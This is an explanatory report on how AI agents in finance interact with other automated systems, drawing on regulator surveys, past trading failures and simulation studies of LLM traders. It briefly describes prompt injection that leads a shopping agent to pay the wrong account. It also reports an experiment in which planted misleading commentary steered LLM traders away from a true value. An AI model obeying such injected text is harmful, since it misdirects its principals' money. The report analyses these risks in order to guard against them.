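# How AI agents in finance interact with, and attack, other automated systems

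## Which AI systems meet in finance, and what are they allowed to do?

Banks, trading firms, shops and consumers are beginning to hand financial tasks to AI agents. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through software tools, with limited human direction. It might compare loans, sort customer complaints, write code for a bank or, less often so far, place an order or send a payment. Finance relied on automation long before AI agents. Exchanges match orders by computer, trading firms run algorithms that buy and sell without a person approving each order, and banks score card payments for fraud as they happen. So an AI agent in finance mostly interacts with other automated systems, and their responses affect what it does next.

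Harm can result even when every system works as its owner intended. A rule to sell when prices fall may be sensible for one fund but ruinous when fifty funds follow it. Automated trading has deepened market crashes before, but those crashes involved older algorithms, and most of the evidence on AI agents comes from simulations and tests. *The Mills Review*, published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, raises the broader concern that as firms and consumers delegate more, risks shift from harm within a single firm towards harm across the system.

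### One purchase, several machines

Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces only text, so it cannot buy anything by itself. Software called the harness runs the model and connects it to tools and other systems. The harness gives the model a list of tools, runs a tool when the model outputs a request for it, and feeds the result back to the model as text. This loop repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

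An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Economists use the word for centuries-old arrangements such as owner and steward, and the risk that the agent may not do what the principal wants is just as old. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a speech in which Jonathan Hall made this point. Hall was then an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the whole UK financial system. He said that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation".

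Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to find running shoes for under £100 and buy them. The agent searches the web and opens a chat with a shop, where the merchant's agent answers questions about sizes and quotes £92. The shopping agent's model proposes to pay. Before the harness sends anything, a fixed rule compares £92 with the customer's limit. A rule-based check like this, between what a model proposes and what the system carries out, is an execution boundary. The payment request then reaches the customer's bank, where a fraud model computes a risk score from the amount, time, device and merchant. The fraud model is typically a statistical model fitted to past payments, with no LLM in it. If the score is too high, the bank refuses the payment. A purchase made at three in the morning from a data centre, rather than from the customer's phone, could easily look like theft even though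 the customer asked for it.

The purchase has three principals (customer, merchant and bank), and none of them can observe all of it. The bank in particular has to guess what the customer authorised. In its November 2026 expectations, the FCA asks firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, which consents it acts under and what it may do, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The FCA also asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by AI agents at all.

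An LLM agent may plan differently on each run, unlike a rule-based algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input. It also takes in ordinary text, some of it written by strangers. Many LLM agents run on the same few base models and may share their weaknesses, whereas algorithms written separately by different firms tend to have different flaws.

### Where the systems meet

Agents can meet inside a single firm. The Bank of England has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000, according to its chief technology officer, Simon Bullers, in Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. With this many agents, one can easily use another's summary as a source and repeat any error in it. Because the firm owns both agents, it can log every message between them and switch either one off.

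Contact between firms, or between a firm and its customers, is harder to oversee because nobody holds both agents' logs. Examples include the shoe purchase and a negotiation between two companies' purchasing agents. According to Legal 500, four UK regulators, including the FCA, said in a joint statement on 30 October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. This settles who is legally responsible when an agent breaks a rule, but it helps less when two agents each follow the rules and their combined behaviour causes harm.

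AI systems in finance also interact indirectly, through shared prices, data, models and suppliers. Two trading agents may never exchange a message, but when one sells, the price drops and the other reacts. Two banks' agents may run on the same model in the same data centre without either bank knowing. Indirect contact can lead to herding, in which many participants take the same action at once because they copy one another or react alike to the same information. The Bank of England told lawmakers in April 2026 that it would test for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). By November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was examining both agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across institutions, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports.

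Gong, a finance researcher at University College London, splits a financial agent into four layers in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026). The layers take in data, reason about it, form a strategy, and execute the strategy under controls. An agent can cover all four steps, whereas older automation covered one or two. Gong argues that the risk to the financial system depends less on how clever the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them. The framework uses five quantities: how much agents differ from one another, how tightly their decisions connect to execution, how concentrated their infrastructure is, how much autonomy they have, and how much of their behaviour supervisors can observe. The list is plausible and useful for reading adoption surveys, which mostly measure only autonomy. Gong acknowledges that the empirical work, a study of how share prices moved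 when companies disclosed new agent capabilities, does not validate the full model.

### How the harm arises

Knowing where two systems interact is not enough to predict what will go wrong between them. The shoe purchase, for example, can fail in four quite different ways.

A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail together because they share a model, supplier or data source, rather than because the fault spread from one to another. For example, if ten banks rented the same fraud model and its supplier shipped a faulty update, all ten could start refusing honest shoppers in the same minute.

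In a cascade, one system's action triggers harmful actions or failures in others. A shopping agent whose payment fails may try again, then try another card. If a million agents do that, the retries flood the payment network and slow it down for other users. It matters whether a firm faces a cascade or a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail for the same reason, because the remedies differ. A second supplier of fraud models limits common-cause failure and a cap on retries limits this kind of cascade, but neither remedy addresses the other problem.

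Agents can behave strategically towards each other without malfunctioning. Over thousands of sales, a merchant's agent may learn to quote £99 to any shopping agent that mentions a £100 limit. Several merchants' agents may each keep prices high because price cuts have never raised their profits. In both cases, the agents serve their merchants well and customers pay more. A spare supplier or a cap on retries would not help.

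The remaining possibility is deliberate attack. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone may plant text in a product page so that a shopping agent takes it as an instruction to pay a different account. An attacker may also use AI agents to break into the bank directly. A bank can estimate next year's server failures from last year's count, but it can't estimate attacks this way, because attackers choose their time and method after studying its defences.

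A single event can combine an attack, a common-cause failure and a cascade. For example, an attacker might corrupt a supplier that several systems share, causing them to fail together, and the retries that follow are a cascade.

### How much autonomy firms give their agents

The most detailed figures on what firms permit come from the UK. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of the subject, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). They had replies from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of those completed the full survey, with its detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results by level of autonomy:

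| Level of autonomy | What the agent may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Inform or recommend, while people decide | 80% |
| Action within set limits | Carry out actions that predefined rules allow | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy | Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

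The rows overlap because one firm may run several kinds of agent. The top figure is also the share of firms that have any agent, and another 14% plan to introduce one within a year. The bottom figure, 2%, represents two of the 105 firms.

The figures for sensitive tasks are also low. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of firms use agents, or plan to within the year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. That is at most about nine firms for each task. The most common agents help with office work and write code. About 16% of firms use agents for automated messages to customers, and the figure rises to 34% when planned deployments are included. Large trading houses seem equally cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*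 (2026).

These results call for some caution, because the firms reported on themselves and the figures describe only the participants, not the whole sector. The percentages also give a small broker the same weight as a high-street bank. This could matter a lot, because the ten largest users among the respondents account for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of the most important ones, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents were a major bank, the 2% figure would be misleading. An agent with no authority to make payments can also still affect them if its firm lets it write code for the payment system.

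The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to Banking Dive. Much of the gap between that 93% and the British survey's 2% may come from what counts as autonomy. If the term covers every level in the table higher than decision support, at least 46 of every 80 British firms with agents (about 58%) grant some autonomy, and the share could be as high as 88% if the three groups of firms do not overlap. The two surveys also asked different firms. Most of the firms that answered the British survey do not let agents act with little supervision.

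In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's worldwide survey, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of respondents from the financial sector reported active use of agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% "scaling or transforming". TechCentral (2026) gives these numbers in its account of a report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that coordinates financial regulators and issues non-binding standards. Burges Salmon, in *An eye on AI in financial services*, puts the share beyond the pilot stage at around 21% and thinks it consists mostly of young technology firms whose agents do well-defined, repeatable tasks. The Cambridge categories measure how far a roll-out has progressed, not what the agents are allowed to do, so a firm at the "scaling" stage might have a thousand agents that only summarise documents.

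Agents that act are probably even rarer among customers. In the FCA's *AI consumer research*, which covered 5,026 people, 16% used an AI tool for some personal finance task. Of that group, 72% had it summarise or explain information and 61% asked it for suggestions. The shopping agent with a payment tool therefore goes beyond how most people use AI for their finances. That may change soon. The FCA's Jessica Rusu told Reuters in December 2025 that she expected early consumer products to arrive "in earnest" in early 2026 (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

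### Many firms, few suppliers

Tight limits on what an agent may do reduce the chance that one firm's agent sets off a cascade, but they do little against a common-cause failure. If a bank's staff rely on an AI system for every credit decision, it harms the bank when that system fails or makes errors, even if the system has no power to act.

On this count the British survey is less comforting. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, against 33% in 2024, and 53% of those that firms classed as highly material, against 35%, according to DIGIT. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported with such companies. For providers that rent out access to AI models, the top three had 54%, as Lewis Silkin reports. The equivalent figures two years earlier were 73% for cloud and 44% for models, in Lewis Silkin's *FCA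 and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). The set of respondents and the questions both changed between the surveys, so the rise may be partly an artefact. The level is high in either year. (These are shares of relationships. They do not show how much work runs through each supplier, nor how many firms would stop if one of them failed.)

Firms also know less about the systems they rent. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% rely on deep technical understanding for the AI systems they build, but only 24% do so for systems from outside. Legal 500 reports that 81% rely on vendor assurances and contracts for their most important outside systems. A vendor may give accurate assurances about its product without saying who else uses it, which determines how many firms fail together.

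The FPC wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November that recent incidents had illustrated the difficulty of controlling both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics", and that common technologies and providers were tying the financial system more closely together. On 10 July, UK authorities had already designated the cloud providers Amazon's AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle as critical third parties, which brings them under the supervision of the financial regulators, according to techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. Firms have been slower to prepare for the loss of a supplier. Many said in the survey that their cloud relationships were both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

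## How have automated systems already set off failures in one another?

Much of what could go wrong between AI agents has already happened between simpler programs. The evidence on these older failures is better than most of the evidence on AI agents, because investigators could often examine the order records.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. They were already down more than 4% that day on bad news about European government debt. The main account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

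The trouble started in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to the New York Times summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

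The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it completed the order. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands in one minute, it tried to sell about 1,800 in the next. This rule makes sense as long as high volume means plenty of buyers. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took over five hours to sell in that earlier sale, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

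Trading volume was high that afternoon even though there were few buyers. Many of the contracts the selling program sold probably went first to high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long. These firms had accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, while trading almost 140,000 in total. All of this trading counted as volume, so the selling program sped up. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and added only about 200 to their holdings. By then, outstanding offers to buy E-minis came to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

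At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased and buyers came back. The price then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes, as Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange's parent company, told the US Senate. The selling program was still running and sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts as the price recovered.

By this time the fall had spread to individual shares, because arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, had been buying cheap E-minis and selling shares. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and many stopped at around the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error. Some firms cut back their trading, and a significant number withdrew altogether.

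Customers' orders to sell at any available price kept arriving. With the buyers gone, some of these orders could be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post far from the market because the rules require them to quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Procter & Gamble's shares fell by about 36% at one point, as Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the Senate. The Dow Jones index was down roughly 1,000 points at its lowest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, but ended the day down only 3.2%.

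Stopping limited each market maker's losses, but when many firms did it together, it removed the buyers that everyone else's systems relied on.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the emphasis on one order. It said the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge and made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran.

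Neither percentage is good evidence of how much the order contributed to the fall. The program aimed for 9%, so we would expect a share just below that even if the order did great damage. The day's total volume is also a poor basis for comparison, because it includes all the contracts that fast traders passed back and forth. It is more informative to look at investors who were changing their holdings for longer than a few seconds. During the 13-minute fall, the sellers among them sold over 80,000 contracts net, by the official count, including about 35,000 from this program. The buyers among them bought about 50,000, which left a gap of around 30,000. The program's sales were therefore large enough to account for the whole gap, although other investors might have behaved differently without it.

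However, the program sold even more contracts after the pause, and prices rose. So the order can't have been enough to crash the market without a shortage of buyers.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records linking each E-mini trade over four days to an account, and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They were much more likely than ordinary market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before the price moved. On a calm day this speeds up price changes by a few milliseconds and does little else. When prices are already falling, it uses up the remaining offers to buy sooner. Other traders, including market makers, then get worse prices, which may lead market makers to hold smaller positions and absorb less selling in a crisis. This last step is the weakest, because the team could not measure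 the cost to market makers directly after the CFTC cut off academic access to the data. The paper also doesn't independently confirm the official account, which drew on an early version of the same analysis.

Manipulation may also have contributed to the crash. In May 2010, Duffy told the Senate that the exchange's staff had found no evidence of improper trading. In 2015, US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao had used a program to keep large sell orders in the E-mini market, slightly too far from the current price to trade. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The CFTC said that his orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May, which is a weaker claim than that he caused the crash. He had also switched the program off minutes before the steepest part of the fall.

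The best-supported explanation is that a large order, executed regardless of price, interacted with rapid trading in a market already short of buyers. The rapid trading made the market look as if it could absorb more. How much Sarao contributed is still uncertain.

### What regulators changed

Regulators adopted two kinds of safeguard after the crash. A circuit breaker halts or slows trading once a set threshold is crossed. A pre-trade check applies to one firm's orders before they reach an exchange.

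US exchanges already had circuit breakers for the whole market, but these required a 10% fall in the Dow, and on 6 May it fell by about 9%. In April 2013 a revised version took effect. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall ends the day's trading. (The two shorter halts do not apply near the end of the day.)

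Individual shares got protection sooner. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC introduced five-minute trading pauses for large companies' shares that moved by 10% in five minutes. A system called Limit Up-Limit Down later replaced these pauses. It blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

The pre-trade checks came from Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls. These controls are an execution boundary, like the shopping agent's spending limit.

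### Knight Capital's forgotten code

The rule had applied for about a year when a failure at Knight Capital showed that the rule achieves little if a firm does not connect its limits to its trading systems. Knight was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what went wrong.

In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. The new code reused an on/off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the step that counted the shares elsewhere in the code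 and had not retested Power Peg. So if anything switched the function on, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions and merged with a competitor within a year.

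Knight had several chances to stop the unwanted trades. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. No program enforced the limit and the monitoring screen did not display it, so staff had to remember it and notice when the account exceeded it. While trying to find the fault, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which let orders trigger the old function there too.

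The original fault was inside one firm, but it affected other traders through prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some people who traded with Knight or alongside it got a bargain and others overpaid, and none of them could tell that the orders were a mistake.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the new rule (SEC, 2013). A working limit on the firm's total positions would probably have ended the episode much sooner, because it would work even if no one knew why the orders were wrong.

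### One false tweet

Pre-trade checks are less useful when every firm intends the orders it sends. On 23 April 2013, shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% within a few minutes, a paper loss of roughly $136 billion. The Associated Press and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

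Some trading firms ran programs that scanned news feeds and Twitter for words such as "explosion" and traded on them before a person could finish reading. The speed of the fall suggests that these programs were heavily involved. But some of the selling may have come from people who read the tweet, or from other programs that sell whenever prices drop. No official inquiry like the one in 2010 measured how much each group sold, so the usual claim that news-reading algorithms caused the crash is plausible but unproven.

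The false message was a common cause of the selling, and the falling price may have added a cascade by triggering more. Neither new safeguard was suited to this. A 1% fall was far too small to trigger the revised market-wide circuit breakers, which had come into force two weeks earlier. Pre-trade checks look for orders that are too large or obviously mistaken, and an ordinary sale based on a false report is neither. An advisory committee set up after the 2010 crash had already suggested that the five-second pause, though it had worked well, might be too short after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

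In 2000, before programs could read, a fake press release erased $2.2 billion of the technology company Emulex's market value in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026) recount the hoax in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* In their tests, three current LLMs also sold everything they held after reading the release.

### Bait for trading bots

In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million in 12 seconds by trading against bots on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain without a central operator. New transactions wait in a public queue, and computers called validators take turns adding them to the record in batches called blocks.

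Because the queue is public, bots can see other people's trades before they go through and profit from them. In a sandwich trade, a bot buys a token just before a customer's large purchase, then sells it after that purchase has pushed up the price. The customer pays more as a result. The bot's purchase loses money unless the other two transactions follow, so the bot submits all three as a bundle that should go through in exactly that order or not at all, as a blockchain executive explained in CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024).

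The bots also relied on a go-between program called a relay to keep the contents of a proposed block secret until the validator had signed a commitment to publish that block. When one of their validators was due for its turn, the brothers placed eight bait transactions in the queue, and the bots built sandwich trades around them. The validator then signed a commitment with two important fields set to zero, so the block could never be valid. The relay did not check those fields and released the contents, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case*.

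The Ethereum network rejected the invalid block, which left the brothers free to publish another. The new block kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with the brothers' own sales. The bots' purchases pushed up the price, the brothers sold to them, and the bots were left with almost worthless tokens, as BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* describes. The network fined the brothers' validator one ether, then worth about $1,800, according to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*.

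US prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money, among other offences. Their trial ended in November 2025 because the jury could not agree on a verdict. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. She held that the government had not proved a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires, according to Protos' *Code is Law*. The bait contained no promise to the bots, and the false fields had deceived nobody because the relay never checked them. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and did not rule on whether the scheme was moral. The decision closes the case, UA.News reports.

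The brothers exploited the bots without breaking into them. They needed only to know how the bots would respond to a large pending purchase and to find the one program in the chain that failed to check its input. Sarao's fake orders also worked by giving other people's programs something to react to. Sarao traded on a regulated exchange and pleaded guilty to a crime, whereas the brothers acted on a network with no such rules and a court found no fraud. An owner whose agent trades in unregulated markets may therefore have no remedy if someone tricks the agent.

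### Does AI add new risks?

These failures all happened without LLMs. The Bank of England's AI Consortium, whose members come from banks, technology firms and universities and speak for themselves rather than for the Bank, discussed what AI might change on 9 February 2026. Some members wanted its workshop on contagion to consider whether AI-driven market scenarios really pose new risks compared with algorithmic trading in general, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Members also said AI could pose new risks because it brings "non-determinism and scale effects" that are absent from traditional systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way.

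A good deal of history supports the sceptical answer. A program that ignored price, untested code, a false headline and a baited trap each caused large losses, and all involved ordinary software. An AI agent could fail in any of these ways, and a hard limit on its positions would help for the same reason it would have helped Knight Capital.

People could not intervene in the 14 seconds before the 2010 pause, and an LLM usually takes far longer to respond than a high-frequency trader's program, so the speed of AI agents is probably not new. But agents could speed up decisions that people used to make slowly, such as whether to believe a news story. The members noted that agents may shorten the time for decisions so much that people struggle to intervene, and some worried that a kill switch could block payments.

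Non-determinism is a more convincing difference between LLM agents and older trading systems. Investigators could trace Knight's losses to one function on one server, and anyone who ran that function again would have seen the same fault. With an LLM agent, a passed test gives less assurance about the next run. This makes it harder to predict whether agents will all sell at the same moment, but it doesn't always make the market more dangerous, because agents that respond differently from one another are less likely to do so.

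The members did not explain what they meant by scale effects, but they may have meant that many more people can now use automated traders. In 2010, mainly professional firms owned such programs. By September 2026, the retail broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 trading accounts run by agents, according to Wang and Saxena. Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker to check each customer's orders against that customer's limits, but thousands of small orders can all pass those checks and still push the price in the same direction.

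## Do AI trading agents amplify price swings when they read the same signals?

The effect of thousands of small orders on a price depends mostly on how alike the orders are. If half the agents buy while the other half sell, their orders largely cancel out, but if most of them read the same headline and sell, very little cancels.

### Why agreement matters more than individual error

Suppose n agents each place one order per round of trading, with purchases counted as positive and sales as negative. Assume each agent's orders average zero over many rounds and have variance s², so s is the typical size of one order. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' orders, which is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

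The variance of a sum equals the individual variances plus the covariances between all the pairs. Each of the n agents contributes s². Each agent also pairs with n − 1 others, and every such pairing contributes r s². The total order flow therefore has variance

n s² + n(n − 1) r s² = n s² [1 + (n − 1) r].

If 100 agents each place an order with a standard deviation of s = 1, and the orders are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the total is 10. It rises to about 55 if the correlation between any two agents' orders is r = 0.3, and to 100 if r = 1.

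Suppose these orders are mistakes, and each agent's typical mistake is halved. At r = 0.3, the total still has a standard deviation of about 28, nearly three times that of 100 uncorrelated agents whose typical mistakes are twice as large. With mistakes at their original size, even a correlation of 0.03, which would be hard to notice between two agents, doubles the total's standard deviation from 10 to 20. The effect grows with the number of agents, and with 10,000 of them the same correlation multiplies the standard deviation by 17.

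Dividing the total by n gives the average order, whose variance is (1 − r) s²/n + r s². As more agents join, the first term shrinks towards zero, so the variance falls towards r s² but never below it.

We can't tell from the formula whether a large order flow is harmful. If a share worth £120 trades at £100, a hundred agents that all buy it are correcting the price.

### A market full of LLM traders

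*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by splitting each trader's order into two parts. The first responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and the second covers everything else, such as reactions to price trends, news stories or a shortage of cash. When traders agree in the first part, the price moves towards the true value, while agreement in the second produces the floor.

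The simulated market had one asset and three kinds of participant: LLM traders, "noise traders" who buy and sell at random, and a market maker who always quotes a price to both buyers and sellers. The LLM traders saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the asset's true value. They chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much to trade. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the net order per trader. The true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds.

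Each run used copies of one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The share of LLM traders varied from none to all, with five runs per setting. For all three models, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of LLM traders rose. When every trader was an LLM, the average gap between the price and the true value was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously when it saw a gap.

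This is an easy standard to meet, since the LLMs had an estimate of the right answer and replaced traders who knew nothing. Still, the result shows that agents that act alike can steady a market when their shared information is good.

The team then added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's input in every round. In one version, the commentary was generic and pointed in no consistent direction, and markets with LLM traders still tracked the true value better than markets with only noise traders. In the other version, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. The benefit then disappeared, and the price strayed further from the true value as the number of LLM traders increased. With only LLM traders, the average gap was five to seven times that of the market with only noise traders. Every order pushed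 the price towards the true value when the commentary was generic, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did when it was misleading.

The size of this effect can be explained without any theory of correlated reasoning. Correcting an estimate that is 25–30% too high means lowering it by a little over a fifth, and if every agent obeys an instruction to undervalue the asset by that much, the price will settle that much too low. The experiment shows that LLM traders often follow text in their feed over a figure that contradicts it, but not how often real news would mislead them all in the same direction. The simulated market also had nobody who could exploit the mistake. In a real market, a fund that distrusted the commentary could buy the cheap shares and push the price back up.

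Volatility rose with the share of LLM traders under both kinds of commentary, even when the LLMs also made prices more accurate. For Haiku and Gemini, it rose more sharply under misleading commentary. Some of the added volatility is healthy, because a price that tracks an asset's value has to jump when the value does.

### Do more capable models act more alike?

In a separate test, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario, removed the part of each model's orders that the gap explained, and measured how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models, as measured by two general rankings unrelated to trading, matched more closely. Capability and a shared provider together explained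 48% or 58% of the variation in how closely pairs matched, depending on the ranking, but sharing a provider made no significant difference by itself. Across the whole panel, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and would fall only to a floor of 0.010, about half, with an unlimited number of similar models.

If this result holds up, a bank that switches to another company's model to differ from its rivals may gain little. But the result may be weaker than it seems. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs provide much less independent evidence than 21 separate observations would. Most of the models were also small and cheap.

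Weaker models probably give more erratic answers, and random noise lowers the measured correlation even if the models' underlying tendencies are identical. The correlation, r, would then rise with capability while the floor, r s², stayed the same. The paper acknowledges that the floor rises only if correlation grows faster than the remaining variance shrinks, but it gives one floor for the whole panel and doesn't compare strong and weak models. The remainders also include sensible reactions to the analysts' views, which were the same for every model, so not all of this agreement should be called error.

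Research outside this experiment also suggests that LLMs make similar errors, though. Ross and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 LLMs by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. Wang and Saxena cite a study of prediction markets in which ten LLM forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If that count follows the formula above, the correlation is nearly 0.7. Current LLMs seem likely to share many of their errors, but it is much less certain that better models will make the problem worse.

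### Copying others and reacting alike

LLMs seem less prone than people to the kind of herding that comes from copying other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used LLMs to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) had run with 32 finance professionals. Participants trade an asset that turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private hint about its value that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier traders did. Traders are copying if they buy because others have bought, regardless of their own hint.

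Hansen and Lee had four LLMs take the professional traders' place in the experiment. The LLMs followed their own hints in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, while the professionals did so in 46–51%. In the fuller results Hansen and Lee presented in June 2026, the LLMs never followed the crowd against their own hint. The professionals did so in only about 5–6% of decisions, which left little room for improvement.

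The LLMs avoided copying partly because they mistakenly ignored the evidence in earlier trades. In one session, most of the earlier traders had bought, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 if its hint was good and 30 if it was bad, using only the hint. But the earlier traders probably had hints of their own, so their purchases were also evidence. With that evidence included, the correct values are 96 and 83, so buying is right in either case.

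When Hansen and Lee gave the LLMs extra guidance on maximising profit, they copied the crowd in 47% of decisions, out of the 82% in which copying was profitable. A trading firm would probably use something closer to this version, since it would tune its agents for profit. Profitable copying can still destabilise a market. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that copying raises the correlation between traders and adds to the risk of extreme losses, whether or not it is profitable.

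Liu, in *AI and Financial Stability*, a response to the study, asks what would count as a private hint for an LLM in practice, when almost all the information available to it is public. I think this objection is decisive against reading the study as reassurance about markets. Suppose 100 traders each follow a separate hint that is right 70% of the time. The chance that half or more of them are wrong is less than one in ten thousand. If they all follow the same hint, the chance that all 100 are wrong is 30%. In the version of the experiment where the LLMs stuck most closely to their hints, three of the four models followed them every time, so with a shared hint those three would all have placed the same order. Hansen and Lee say their study did not cover the correlation that comes from many firms using similar models.

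The LLMs did share one quirk. When red stood for good news and green for bad, their rate of following the hint fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions they traded the wrong way on both hints. Models trained on the same human writing may well misread the same unusual input.

### Bubbles in simulated markets

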